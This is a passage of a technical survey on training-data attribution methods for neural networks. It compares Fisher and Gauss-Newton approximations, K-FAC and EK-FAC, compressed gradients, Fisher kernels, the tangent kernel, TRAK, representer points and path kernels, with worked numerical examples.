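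The discarded part is small when the network fits its training data, because each of its terms contains a factor $r_{ik}$. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) bounds the error by a quantity that shrinks with these factors and is zero for a perfect fit.

The Fisher information matrix starts from gradients instead of second derivatives. For each training input, it averages the outer product of the gradient with itself over labels drawn from the model's own predictions:

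$$F = \frac1n\sum_i \sum_y p(y\mid x_i)\; g(x_i,y)\,g(x_i,y)^\top.$$

Most classifiers end in a softmax, which exponentiates the class scores and divides by their sum to get a vector of probabilities $p$. The gradient of the loss with respect to the class scores is then the residual $p - e_y$, where $e_y$ is the label written as a vector. Averaging over labels drawn from $p$ gives

$$\sum_y p_y\,(p-e_y)(p-e_y)^\top = \operatorname{diag}(p) - pp^\top.$$

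This is also the second derivative of the loss with respect to the class scores, $C_i$ in the formula for $G$, and it does not depend on the true label. So $F$ and $G$ are equal for softmax classifiers, including language models that predict the next token. Ordinary gradients with sampled labels are therefore enough to estimate $G$. Fisher kernels use the inverse of the same matrix.

### The empirical Fisher matrix

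A common shortcut is to compute the gradients with the true training labels instead of labels sampled from the model, since attribution needs those gradients anyway. This gives the empirical Fisher matrix, but Kunstner and colleagues stress that it is not a sample estimate of the Fisher matrix, because its labels come from the data.

With two classes, the Fisher matrix weights each example by $p(1-p)$ and the empirical Fisher matrix weights it by $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label.

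| Probability of correct label | Fisher weight | Empirical Fisher weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.9801 |

When a binary classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, the example's weight in the empirical Fisher matrix is 99 times smaller than in the true Fisher, and when that probability is 0.01, the weight is 99 times larger. Once a network fits most of its training set, the few examples it fits badly therefore dominate the empirical matrix.

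For squared loss, the matrix can even be zero. The three points from the regression example have a total curvature of 6, but their squared gradients add up to only 1.17. Dividing by 1.17 instead of 6 would make every estimated change in slope about five times as large. If the points lay exactly on a line through the origin, the squared gradients would add up to zero while the curvature stayed at 6. With one parameter, using squared gradients in place of the curvature only changes the scale of the scores, but with many parameters it distorts some directions more than others, which can change the ranking of the training examples.

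The two matrices are close when the model's predicted probabilities match the true distribution of labels, which Kunstner and colleagues argue is unlikely in practice. Their examples concern optimisation, so they don't measure how much the difference harms attribution. LoRIF does use the shortcut for attribution. Li and colleagues call its matrix a Gauss-Newton approximation, but they build it from stored training gradients and add damping, so in the terms used here it is a damped empirical Fisher matrix.

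### K-FAC and EK-FAC

The Gauss-Newton matrix is as large as the Hessian. The simplest way to shrink it is to keep one block per layer and set everything between layers to zero. Each block can then be inverted separately, but the approximation ignores interactions between layers. If each weight of the two-weight network is its own layer, the matrix of ones becomes the identity. Raising one weight while lowering the other then has an approximate curvature of 1 instead of 0.

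A single layer can still be too large. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs it has a million weights, so its block has $10^{12}$ entries. K-FAC (Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature), which Martens and Grosse introduced in 2015 to speed up training, exploits the form of the layer's gradient. The derivative for each weight is the product of an input $a$ to the layer and a backpropagated derivative $\delta$ at one of its outputs. K-FAC averages the two separately:

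$$\mathbb E\big[aa^\top\otimes\delta\delta^\top\big] \;\approx\; \mathbb E\big[aa^\top\big]\otimes\mathbb E\big[\delta\delta^\top\big] = A\otimes S.$$

The Kronecker product $\otimes$ replaces each entry of the first matrix with that entry times the whole second matrix. Inverting the product only requires inverting $A$ and $S$, which have a million entries each.

K-FAC's approximation is exact if $aa^\top$ and $\delta\delta^\top$ are uncorrelated. But suppose a weight has input 2 and backpropagated derivative 0 on one example, and input 0 and derivative 2 on another. Its gradient is the product of the two, which is zero on both examples, so its true curvature is 0. K-FAC multiplies the average squared input, 2, by the average squared derivative, 2, and gets 4.

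EK-FAC keeps the eigenvectors of $A\otimes S$ but uses another pass over the data to measure the mean squared gradient along each of them directly. In the one-weight example, this gives the correct value of 0. In a larger layer, the eigenvectors may be wrong, and EK-FAC can't correct them.

Unlike LiSSA, EK-FAC does most of its computation once and reuses it for every test case. Zhu and Cangelosi argue that EK-FAC is also more accurate for large models, but their error bound assumes that it has the true eigenvectors. More computation can make LiSSA more accurate, but not EK-FAC. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* introduces ASTRA, which uses EK-FAC to rescale the steps of LiSSA's series. This evens out steep and flat directions, so the series needs hundreds of steps instead of thousands. On a convolutional network, the LDS was 0.25 with EK-FAC and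 0.6 with ASTRA scores averaged over several trained networks.

### Which approximation costs the most accuracy

In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) measured how much each approximation degrades influence estimates, using networks small enough for them to compute the exact Hessian. They trained fully connected networks on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels, and varied the depth, width and number of training epochs (passes over the data). For each setting, they retrained the network 5,000 times, using 50 seeds on each of 100 random halves of the data. Instead of damping, they ignored eigenvalues smaller than 0.0001 in absolute value.

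They computed the LDS and also measured the inversion error directly. If $\hat H^{-1}$ is the approximate inverse, then $H\hat H^{-1}v$ should equal $v$, and the error is the squared distance between the two divided by the squared length of $v$. Both measures generally got worse with each approximation, from the Hessian to Gauss-Newton, layer blocks, EK-FAC and finally K-FAC.

The first number in each table cell is the percentage of the total increase in inversion error, and the second is the percentage of the total loss in LDS.

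| Layers, width, epochs | Hessian to Gauss-Newton | Gauss-Newton to blocks | Blocks to EK-FAC | EK-FAC to K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 16, 10 | 4 / 72 | 7 / 13 | 30 / −2 | 60 / 18 |
| 8, 16, 100 | 3 / 19 | 13 / 26 | 27 / 30 | 58 / 24 |
| 8, 16, 1,000 | 0 / 5 | 8 / 47 | 51 / 9 | 41 / 39 |
| 4, 16, 100 | 0 / 40 | 9 / 25 | 39 / 12 | 52 / 24 |
| 1, 16, 100 | 0 / 12 | 7 / 9 | 29 / 34 | 65 / 46 |
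| 1, 32, 100 | 1 / 12 | 20 / 47 | 9 / 10 | 70 / 31 |
| 1, 64, 100 | 4 / 19 | 22 / 25 | 39 / 21 | 35 / 35 |
| 1, 128, 100 | 9 / 14 | 20 / 43 | 26 / 10 | 45 / 32 |

Hong and colleagues conclude that K-FAC's incorrect eigenvalues account for most of the inversion error, and this holds in most rows. They also conclude that these eigenvalues account for most of the loss in attribution accuracy, but the step from EK-FAC to K-FAC never accounts for half of the loss in LDS and is the largest contributor in only two of the eight settings. A small inversion error can greatly reduce attribution accuracy if it falls in directions that matter for the scores.

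Training time changes which approximation matters. After 10 epochs, when the residuals are still large, switching to the Gauss-Newton matrix causes 72% of the lost LDS. After 1,000 epochs it causes 5%, as the bound from Kunstner and colleagues would suggest. By then all the methods also score closer together, so a better matrix helps less.

Greater depth lowered the LDS of every method. It also increased the curvature between layers, which block-diagonal approximations discard, and made the eigenvectors shared by K-FAC and EK-FAC less accurate. That second finding undercuts Zhu and Cangelosi's assumption. Width had smaller effects on overall accuracy.

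The experiments include no convolutional networks or transformers. Practical systems also use damping, which would hide some of the errors in flat directions. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) found no clear benefit from the eigenvalue correction when they applied K-FAC to compressed gradients of GPT-2-type language models.

### Compressed gradients and one-bit storage

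Even when inverting the curvature matrix takes little compute, each new test case requires a dot product with every training gradient. Recomputing those gradients requires another pass over the training set, and storing them takes 16 gigabytes per gradient for a model with 8 billion parameters at two bytes per number.

Compression replaces each gradient with its coordinates along $k$ fixed directions, often random ones. With $k = 1{,}000$, the curvature matrix has only a million entries, so a computer can invert it directly. Random directions approximately preserve dot products, but the error grows with the length of the whole gradient. The error can therefore hide a small component in a flat direction, even though the inverse would have amplified that component.

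Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026), in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs Through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, apply the curvature before compressing. Multiplying both gradients by $(G+\lambda I)^{-1/2}$ turns the influence score into an ordinary dot product. They then proceed layer by layer:

1. Keep the rescaled gradient's coordinates along the EK-FAC eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.
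2. Within that space, find the $k$ directions that capture most of the training gradients, using principal component analysis.
3. Store only the sign of each coordinate, plus one number for their average size.

For example, the coordinates (0.9, −1.1, 1.0, −0.6) are stored as the signs (+, −, +, −) and their average size, 0.9. The test gradient keeps its full precision. If its coordinates are (2, −1, 1, 0), the exact score is 3.9 and the stored version gives 3.6. The scores are close because the original coordinates have similar sizes. For (3.3, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1), which has the same signs and average size, the exact score is 6.8 but the stored version still gives 3.6. Heo and colleagues suggest that rescaling by curvature makes one-bit storage workable by evening out the sizes.

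They tested the method on GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles from the WikiText-2 dataset, using 100 models retrained on random halves of the data. With 96 kilobytes per training example, the method had a higher LDS than every rival compression method had with 1,536 kilobytes. With 384 kilobytes, it came close to uncompressed K-FAC, which needs 162 megabytes. They also removed the 50 to 300 passages the method ranked highest from the training data and retrained with five seeds. This worsened the model's predictions on the test passages more than removing the passages ranked highest by rival compression methods.

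Retraining the OLMo 2 language models, which have up to 32 billion parameters, would have taken too much compute, so Heo and colleagues measured agreement with uncompressed EK-FAC instead. On GPT-2, agreement on the top 20 examples had a correlation of 0.95 with the LDS across 28 configurations, which supports this substitute, but comparing against EK-FAC can't detect errors in EK-FAC itself. The storage figures also leave out the matrices that perform the compression. For the largest model, each example takes 116 kilobytes instead of 62 gigabytes, but the matrices take another 481 gigabytes. That is less than eight uncompressed gradients would take, but as much as about four million compressed ones, so the matrices become a minor part of the total only for training sets much larger than that.

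### Bayesian influence functions

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the inverse altogether. They make many small random changes to the trained parameters and record how the losses vary. If the loss on a training example and the loss on the test case tend to rise and fall together, the example gets a high score:

$$\text{score} = \operatorname{Cov}\big(\ell(z_i;w),\,\ell(z_{\text{test}};w)\big).$$

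The parameter vectors $w$ come from a noisy version of gradient descent that starts at the trained parameters $\theta$:

$$w \leftarrow w - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\Big(\beta n\,\nabla L(w) + \gamma(w-\theta)\Big) + \text{noise of variance }\epsilon.$$

The gradient, estimated from a batch, keeps the training loss low. The term with $\gamma$ pulls the parameters back towards $\theta$, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the training loss. The noise moves the parameters much further along flat directions than along steep ones, so the spread of the parameters contains the same information as the inverse Hessian. If the loss is close to quadratic and $\beta = 1$, the leading term of the covariance is $g_{\text{test}}^\top(nH+\gamma I)^{-1}g_i$, which is the damped influence score with $\gamma$ as the damping.

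The covariance also includes effects that the influence function omits. In the regression example without a pull, the sampled slopes have a variance of 1/6. For the point (2, 2) and the test case at $x = 3$, the leading term is $1.5 \times 0.667 / 6 = 0.167$, which equals the influence score. The curvatures of the two losses add another 0.5, because giving the point less weight widens the spread of sampled slopes, which raises the average test loss. The total of 0.667 is closer to the actual increase of 1.0, but it is an average over many slopes rather than the result for a single retrained model.

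The sampling method works with any differentiable network and has no fitting stage, but each draw requires computing the loss on all the training and test examples being studied. EK-FAC needs a lot of computation at the start, but can reuse the result for many test cases. On a ResNet-9 with 2 million parameters, the two methods predicted retraining results about equally well, and EK-FAC was around five times as fast. On the largest Pythia language model tested, with 2.8 billion parameters, sampling was about a hundred times as fast as EK-FAC for a small job with 400 training passages and 18 queries. Sampling can also score every pair of training and test tokens in the same run.

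That speed comparison didn't include retraining. Kreer and colleagues did retrain Pythia-14M, a much smaller language model. Sampling's best LDS on that model, after a wide search over the sampler's settings, was 0.110, compared with 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for the plain dot product.

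## Fisher kernels and other kernels built from gradients

Influence functions place an inverse curvature matrix between two gradients because they estimate the effect of retraining. Jaakkola and Haussler's *Exploiting generative models in discriminative classifiers* (1998) derives almost the same formula to measure how similar two protein sequences are.

A kernel is a function $k(x,x')$ that measures the similarity of two inputs as the dot product of two feature vectors, $\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')$. A kernel classifier with two classes compares a new input with every training example and adds up the training labels $s_i=\pm1$. The weight of each label depends on the similarity and on a coefficient $\lambda_i$ for that example's importance:

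$$\hat s(x) = \operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i\, s_i\, k(x_i,x)\Big).$$

Each term in the sum is one training example's contribution to the prediction, so writing a neural network in this form would also give an attribution. Researchers have tried several ways of doing this.

### The Fisher kernel and its practical version

Protein and DNA sequences vary in length, which makes it hard to turn them into feature vectors. Jaakkola and Haussler fit a probability model $P(x\mid\theta)$ to the sequences and use the gradient of the log-probability, $u_x = \nabla_\theta \log P(x\mid\theta)$, as the feature vector. It has one entry per parameter, however long the sequence is. Two sequences count as similar if the same small change in the parameters would make both more probable. With the Fisher information matrix $F$, the Fisher kernel is

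$$k(x,x') = u_x^\top F^{-1} u_{x'}.$$

For a classifier, $u_x$ is the negative per-example loss gradient, $-g$. The two minus signs cancel in the kernel, leaving $g^\top F^{-1} g'$.

The Fisher matrix makes the kernel independent of the units of the parameters. Suppose the test gradient is (1, 1), training example A has gradient (1, 0), B has gradient (0, 2), and the Fisher matrix is the identity. A scores 1 and B scores 2. Measuring the first parameter in units ten times as large multiplies the first entry of every gradient by ten. The plain dot products become 100 for A and 2 for B, even though the model's predictions haven't changed. The first diagonal entry of the Fisher matrix grows a hundredfold, so the Fisher kernel still gives 1 and 2. Damping removes this independence, because the constant added to the diagonal doesn't change with the units.

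Jaakkola and Haussler argued that the Fisher information matrix does not matter asymptotically, and they dropped it when classifying proteins because their model had several thousand parameters. Later authors call the resulting kernel, $u_x^\top u_{x'}$, the practical Fisher kernel. It is the same as Grad-Dot, the plain dot product of two per-example gradients.

The gradients can be informative even when the model is poor. In a test on 9,350 DNA fragments, Jaakkola and Haussler chose a model that gives every fragment the same probability. A kernel classifier built on this model's gradients recognised the boundaries between coding and non-coding stretches better than two more realistic probability models did on their own.

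### Choosing a set of training examples

Khanna, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting Black Box Predictions using Fisher Kernels*, used the Fisher kernel to find a small set of training examples that together explain the predictions on a group of test cases. They kept the Fisher matrix because dropping it noticeably changed their results.

Their method represents every training and test example by its gradient, rescaled so that dot products equal Fisher kernel values. It then looks for a few training examples whose weighted sum comes close to the average test example. This is a form of Bayesian quadrature, which estimates an average from a few well-chosen values and uses a kernel to judge how well one value predicts another. Huszár and Duvenaud studied the greedy version, Sequential Bayesian Quadrature, in *Optimally-Weighted Herding is Bayesian Quadrature* (2012).

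For $m$ test cases, let $z_i$ be the average kernel value between training example $i$ and the test cases. Let $K_S$ be the matrix of kernel values among the examples in a set $S$. At each step, the algorithm adds the example that makes

$$z_S^\top K_S^{-1} z_S$$

as large as possible. Geometrically, this is the squared length of the part of the average test vector that the chosen examples can reproduce.

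The $z_i$ term favours examples close to the test cases, and the inverse matrix discounts examples that resemble those already chosen. Suppose the average test vector is (0.8, 0.6), A and B are identical training examples at (1, 0), and C is at (0, 1). Their $z$ values are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6, so a list sorted by $z$ would put A and B on top. The greedy rule picks A first, for a total of 0.64. Adding B would leave the total at 0.64, but adding C raises it to 1, so the rule picks C second. Given two near-identical cat photographs, the method would tend to select one of them and then a less similar example.

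Khanna and colleagues prove that greedy selection does nearly as well as the best set of $r$ examples if it may pick somewhat more than $r$. The number of extra picks depends on the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of small blocks of the kernel matrix. If two training examples are identical, the smallest eigenvalue is zero and the theorem gives no guarantee.

The method also stores a kernel value for every pair of training examples. For 60,000 images, that is 3.6 billion numbers, or about 14 gigabytes at four bytes each. A compressed version of this matrix may be enough. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2022) found in *Learning Representation from Neural Fisher Kernel with Low-rank Approximation* that the Fisher kernels of practical networks have low-rank structure, meaning that a limited number of directions account for most of the matrix.

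Khanna and colleagues tested the selection on a network with two convolutional layers, trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST. They selected the 300 training images most responsible for the network's misclassifications of 4s and 9s in the test set. Then they removed the top 50, 100, 200 or 300 and retrained. Accuracy improved up to 200 removals and got worse at 300, while removing random images generally reduced it. They also picked out by eye the 50 worst-drawn digits among the 300. Removing those helped about as much as removing the algorithm's top 100, but less than removing its top 200.

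Two problems weaken this evidence. The network's accuracy on 4s and 9s was already 98.89%, which leaves about 22 errors among some 2,000 images, so a different random seed could change the count by as much as the removals did. The errors used to choose what to remove also came from the same test set used to measure the improvement.

The spam test avoids that second problem. From 4,137 training emails, Khanna and colleagues set aside 500 with correct labels and flipped the labels of 20% of the rest, about 730 emails. They trained a classifier, looked at its mistakes on the 500 clean emails, and selected the training emails responsible for those mistakes. A simulated reviewer then corrected any flipped labels among them. For the same number of emails checked, this method repaired more labels and gave better accuracy on separate test emails than ranking by self-influence, Koh and Liang's method.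 But self-influence doesn't use the mistakes on the clean emails, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from the Fisher kernel.

### Are influence functions a special case?

Khanna and colleagues state that their method reduces to influence functions when there is one test case, the algorithm picks one training example, and it uses the practical Fisher kernel. The abstract of the conference version, *Interpreting Black Box Predictions using Fisher Kernels* (2019), still lists influence functions as a special case.

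The argument depends on a formula for the Hessian at the trained parameters $\hat\theta$:

$$H_{jk} = \frac{\partial L(\hat\theta)}{\partial\theta_j}\cdot\frac{\partial L(\hat\theta)}{\partial\theta_k}.$$

This can't be right, because both factors are zero at the optimum, which would make the Hessian zero there for every model. The printed proof starts from $\partial L(\hat\theta)/\partial\theta_j = 0$ and differentiates both sides with respect to $\theta_k$. That step is valid only if the equation holds throughout a neighbourhood of $\hat\theta$, but it holds only at the optimum. The same reasoning would show that $\theta^2$ has no curvature at $\theta=0$, since its derivative is zero there.

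Khanna and colleagues may have meant the sum of squared per-example gradients, which is the empirical Fisher matrix. The claim still wouldn't hold, because the empirical Fisher matrix can also be far from the Hessian, as it was in the regression on three points.

A correct link starts from an equation that does hold for every $\theta$, namely that the probabilities of all labels add up to one. Differentiating $\sum_y p(y\mid x;\theta) = 1$ once and then again gives

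$$\sum_y p\,\nabla\log p = 0, \qquad \sum_y p\,\big(\nabla^2\log p + \nabla\log p\,\nabla\log p^\top\big) = 0.$$

Averaging the second equation over the training inputs shows that the Fisher matrix equals the expected Hessian of the loss if the labels were drawn from the model's own predictions. Kunstner and colleagues use this identity to explain how the Fisher matrix relates to curvature.

In logistic regression, the second derivatives don't depend on the labels, so the Hessian equals the Fisher matrix. Without a penalty on the weights, the influence score is then $1/n$ times the Fisher kernel. In a deep network, the two matrices differ by the term containing the residuals. *The Approximate Fisher Influence Function* (Lev and Wilson, 2024) bounds the error in the estimated parameters after removing one example when the Fisher matrix replaces the Hessian. One part of the bound is proportional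 to the total size of the training residuals. The proof assumes strongly convex losses, which deep networks don't have.

The full Fisher kernel approximates influence functions. Khanna and colleagues name the practical kernel in their claim, but that kernel has no curvature matrix. Their conclusion that first derivatives are enough still holds for the full kernel. Lev and Wilson estimate that multiplying a vector by the Fisher matrix takes about three evaluations of the network, compared with four for the Hessian.

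The selection rule also differs from influence functions when both use the same kernel. When it picks one training example for one test case, the rule maximises $k(x_i,x_{\text{test}})^2/k(x_i,x_i)$, whereas influence functions rank examples by $k(x_i,x_{\text{test}})$. Khanna and colleagues also describe influence functions as finding the training example closest to the test case. For a test gradient of (1, 0) and the plain dot product as kernel, these three criteria can each choose a different example.

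| Training gradient | Product | Selection rule | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 1 | 0.8 | **0.5** |
| (2, 2) | **2** | 0.5 | 2.24 |
| (−3, 0) | −3 | **1.0** | 4 |

The selection rule picks the example with gradient (−3, 0), and training on that example would raise the test loss. Squaring lets the rule find harmful examples, which was the purpose of the MNIST test, but the rule can pick helpful ones just as easily. This may partly explain why removing 300 images did worse than removing 200.

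### One formula for several scores

The scores differ less than their names suggest. By the chain rule, a per-example gradient is $g_i = J_i^\top r_i$, where $J_i$ (the Jacobian) and the residual $r_i$ are the same as in the Gauss-Newton formula. Li and colleagues use this to separate a score into three factors. With the sign convention used here, it becomes

$$\text{score} = r_{\text{test}}^\top \;\big(J_{\text{test}}\,M\,J_i^\top\big)\; r_i .$$

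The middle factor is a kernel between two inputs and doesn't involve their labels. The score is Grad-Dot if $M$ is the identity, the influence function if $M$ is $H^{-1}/n$, and the Fisher kernel if $M$ is $F^{-1}$. Li and colleagues found almost no correlation between the effect of one gradient step and the effect of re-optimising the model, and the difference was due to $M$.

The residuals determine how the labels affect the result. Suppose a three-class classifier gives the test example probabilities of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the first class is correct, so the test residual is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). To keep the arithmetic simple, let the kernel be 5 times the identity for every training example.

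| Predicted probabilities | Correct class | Training residual | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | first | (−0.4, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.95 |
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | second | (0.6, −0.7, 0.1) | −1.55 |
| (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | first | (−0.02, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.045 |

Changing the label of the training example reverses the sign of its score. As in logistic regression, an example that the network fits almost perfectly scores close to zero.

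It also follows from the formula that, in logistic regression, a point exactly on the boundary between two classes has a nonzero gradient, because the model gives each class a probability of 0.5 and the residual is therefore half a unit. This corrects a remark by Khanna and colleagues that such points have zero gradient and therefore no similarity to any other point.

Similarity between internal representations leaves out both residuals. Li and colleagues found that adding them closed much of the gap between similarity scores and scores based on the training objective.

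### The neural tangent kernel

Without the residuals, and with the identity in the middle, the formula becomes the neural tangent kernel:

$$K(x,x') = J_x J_{x'}^\top .$$

It measures how much a gradient step that raises the output on $x'$ also raises the output on $x$. As a network's layers become infinitely wide, under a suitable scaling of its parameters, this kernel approaches a fixed function that stays the same throughout training. Training with squared loss until the network fits its data then amounts to kernel regression. For a network with one output $f$, starting from $f_0$, the prediction is

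$$f(x) = f_0(x) + \sum_i \alpha_i K(x,x_i), \qquad \alpha = K^{-1}\big(y - f_0(X)\big),$$

where $K^{-1}$ is the inverse of the matrix of kernel values among the training inputs $X$. Every training example has its own term, as in a kernel classifier.

The fixed kernel depends on the network's architecture and on how its starting weights are drawn, but not on the training data. An infinitely wide network of this kind therefore learns no new features, and real networks do. Take a small network with four weights and output $a_1b_1x_1 + a_2b_2x_2$. Its kernel is

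$$K(x,x') = (a_1^2+b_1^2)\,x_1x_1' + (a_2^2+b_2^2)\,x_2x_2'.$$

If all four weights start at 0.1, the test input (1, 2) has a kernel value of 0.08 with training input P at (0, 2) and 0.02 with training input Q at (1, 0). Suppose training raises $a_1$ and $b_1$ to 1, because only the first coordinate helps to predict the target. The value for P stays at 0.08 but the value for Q rises to 2, so Q goes from a quarter as similar to the test input as P to 25 times as similar.

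For this reason, Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, compute the kernel at the trained parameters, which ties it to the features that the network actually uses. They score a set of training examples by how much more uncertain the prediction would be without it. To make this fast, they build the set greedily, and their first pick maximises

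$$\frac{K(x_i,x_{\text{test}})^2}{\sigma^2 + K(x_i,x_i)},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the assumed noise in the labels. When $\sigma^2$ is zero, this is the rule of Khanna and colleagues with a different kernel. Later picks likewise discount examples that resemble the ones already chosen.

Labels affect this score only through the trained parameters. Tailor and colleagues consider that an advantage because it keeps mislabelled examples from dominating the results. But because the score is a squared kernel without residuals, it can't show which photographs pushed the classifier towards "cat" and which pushed it away.

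### TRAK

TRAK, the attribution method of Park and colleagues, relies on the observation that kernel regression with the tangent kernel of a trained network approximates the network itself. The method treats the network as a linear model whose features are its gradients:

1. Replace the classifier's output by the log-odds of the correct class, $f = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$.
2. Compute the gradient of $f$ for every example and compress it with a random matrix $P$ to $\phi_i = P^\top\nabla_\theta f(z_i)$.
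3. Apply a simplified influence function for logistic regression to these compressed gradients.

With the compressed training gradients as the rows of $\Phi$, one network gives the score

$$\text{score} = \phi_{\text{test}}^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i).$$

TRAK fits the common form. It attributes the log-odds rather than the loss, so the test residual becomes 1. The training residual becomes $1-p_i$, and $M$ is $P(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}P^\top$. The exact Hessian of logistic regression would weight each training example by $p_i(1-p_i)$, but TRAK weights all examples equally and also omits the leverage correction.

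Park and colleagues average the factors of the score over several networks, each trained separately on a random subset of the data. Averaging reduces the effect of random starting weights and batch order, but every kernel in the average is still computed at the end of a training run. In the four-weight network, TRAK would use only the final features, in which the second coordinate hardly matters. If an example with a large second coordinate had influenced the network early in training, the kernel would not reflect that influence.

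### Representer points

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, found an exact decomposition that doesn't require the whole network to behave linearly. It applies to the last layer, which multiplies the final features $h(x)$ by a weight matrix $W$ to produce the class scores. Suppose training minimises the average loss plus a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|W\|^2$. At the minimum, the gradient with respect to $W$ is zero:

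$$\frac1n\sum_i r_i\,h(x_i)^\top + \lambda W = 0.$$

Solving for $W$ and multiplying by the features of a test input gives

$$W h(x) = \sum_i \Big(-\frac{r_i}{\lambda n}\Big)\; h(x_i)\cdot h(x).$$

Each class score is thus a weighted sum of kernel values over the training examples. The kernel is the dot product of the training example's final-layer features with those of the test input, and the example's residual determines its weight. When the dot product is positive, the example raises the score of its own class and lowers the scores of the others.

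The decomposition treats the features as fixed. The earlier layers may have learned to recognise whiskers from a training photograph, but the formula counts only the photograph's effect on the last layer. The formula also holds only if training included the penalty and reached the minimum, so a network trained in some other way needs its last layer refitted first.

Even where the sum is exact, its terms don't measure the effect of removing each example. Suppose we fit one weight to two identical training examples, each with a single feature equal to 1 and a target of 1, using squared loss $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$ and $\lambda = 0.01$. The prediction is 0.990, and each example contributes 0.495. Removing one lowers the prediction only to 0.980, because the other's residual grows and its contribution nearly doubles. The contribution of 0.495 is therefore about 50 times the actual effect of removal.

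### The path kernel

A kernel can take account of changing features if it covers the whole of training. Domingos proposed this in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020). With infinitely small steps, gradient descent moves the parameters at the rate $d\theta/dt = -\nabla L$. For a network with one output, the chain rule gives the rate at which the prediction on $x$ changes, and adding up these changes from the start to time $T$ gives

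$$f_T(x) = f_0(x) - \frac1n\sum_i\int_0^T r_i(t)\,K_t(x,x_i)\,dt.$$

Here $K_t$ is the tangent kernel at time $t$, and the path kernel is the integral of $K_t$ over training, $\int_0^T K_t(x,x')\,dt$. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) explains that the result also holds for learning rates that vary over time, which only add a factor inside the integral.

We can work this out exactly for a small network with output $w_1w_2x$. If both weights start at 0.1 and we train on a single example with input 1 and target 1, the output on that input rises from 0.01 to 1, and the kernel value from 0.02 to 2. With squared loss, the total of $-r(t)$ over training is $\tfrac12\ln 100$, or about 2.30.

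| Method | Change attributed to the example |
|---|---|
| Path formula | 0.99 |
| Kernel frozen at the start, residuals from the whole run | 0.046 |
| Kernel frozen at the end, residuals from the whole run | 4.6 |
| Kernel and residual both taken at the end | 0 |

All of the network's training came from this one example, and only the path formula gives the correct value for the example's contribution. A kernel fixed at its initial value is too small because the weights have not yet grown, and one fixed at its final value is too large because it applies the final weights to the whole run. The last row shows Grad-Dot on a fully trained network, where the score is zero because a perfect fit makes the residual zero.

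Domingos's theorem links gradient-trained models to ordinary kernel machines less closely than its title implies. To get a sum of path kernels with one coefficient per training example, he averages each example's residual over training, weighted by the tangent kernel between that example and the test input. The coefficients therefore change with the test input, whereas those of a standard kernel machine are fixed.

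The path formula also describes only the training run that took place, so its terms do not measure how the prediction would change if a training example were removed. The same is true of the terms in the representer formula.

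## Scores built from the steps of training

The path formula adds up an example's effect on a prediction over a whole training run. Several practical scores do something similar with the actual gradient steps of training. The simplest, Grad-Dot, is based on a single step.

### One step on one example

A gradient step of size $\eta$ on training example $i$ moves the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta g_i$. Expanding the test loss around $\theta$ gives

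$$\ell(z_{\text{test}};\theta-\eta g_i) = \ell(z_{\text{test}};\theta) \;-\; \eta\, g_{\text{test}}\cdot g_i \;+\; \tfrac12\eta^2\, g_i^\top H_{\text{test}}\, g_i \;+\; \dots$$

where $H_{\text{test}}$ is the Hessian of the test loss alone. If the step is small, the $\eta^2$ term hardly matters and the test loss falls by $\eta\, g_{\text{test}}\cdot g_i$. Since $\eta$ is the same for every training example, the dot product alone is enough to rank them.

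The three-point regression shows how small the step has to be. At the fitted slope, the test case $x=3$, $y=3$ has a loss of 0.125 and a gradient of 1.5, and the training point (2, 2) has a gradient of 0.667.

| Step size | Predicted fall in test loss | Actual fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0100 | 0.0098 |
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.080 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.000 |

The largest step takes the prediction from 3.5 to 2.5, as far below the target as it was above. Real training steps are usually small enough for the estimated change to be close to the actual one. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared the two for the training steps of a small network that learned to classify handwritten digits. Over 100 test images, the Pearson correlation was 0.978.

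### How fitting one input moves the output on another

Grad-Dot depends on labels, because every loss gradient contains a residual. Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021), in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, leave the labels out by using the gradient of the network's output. They had trained a network to align satellite images with maps of buildings. The training maps were badly aligned, but after three rounds of training and re-aligning, the median error fell from 18 pixels to 3.5. A network that can't distinguish two inputs has to give them the same output, so errors in their labels partly cancel. To estimate the size of this effect, they needed to know which inputs the network treats as similar.

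Their measure is how much the output on $x'$ moves when someone adjusts the parameters to change the output on $x$. For a network with one output $f$, the smallest parameter change that raises $f(x)$ by $\varepsilon$ is

$$\delta\theta = \varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla f(x)}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2},$$

and it changes $f(x')$ by $\varepsilon$ times

$$k(x \to x') = \frac{\nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla f(x')}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}.$$

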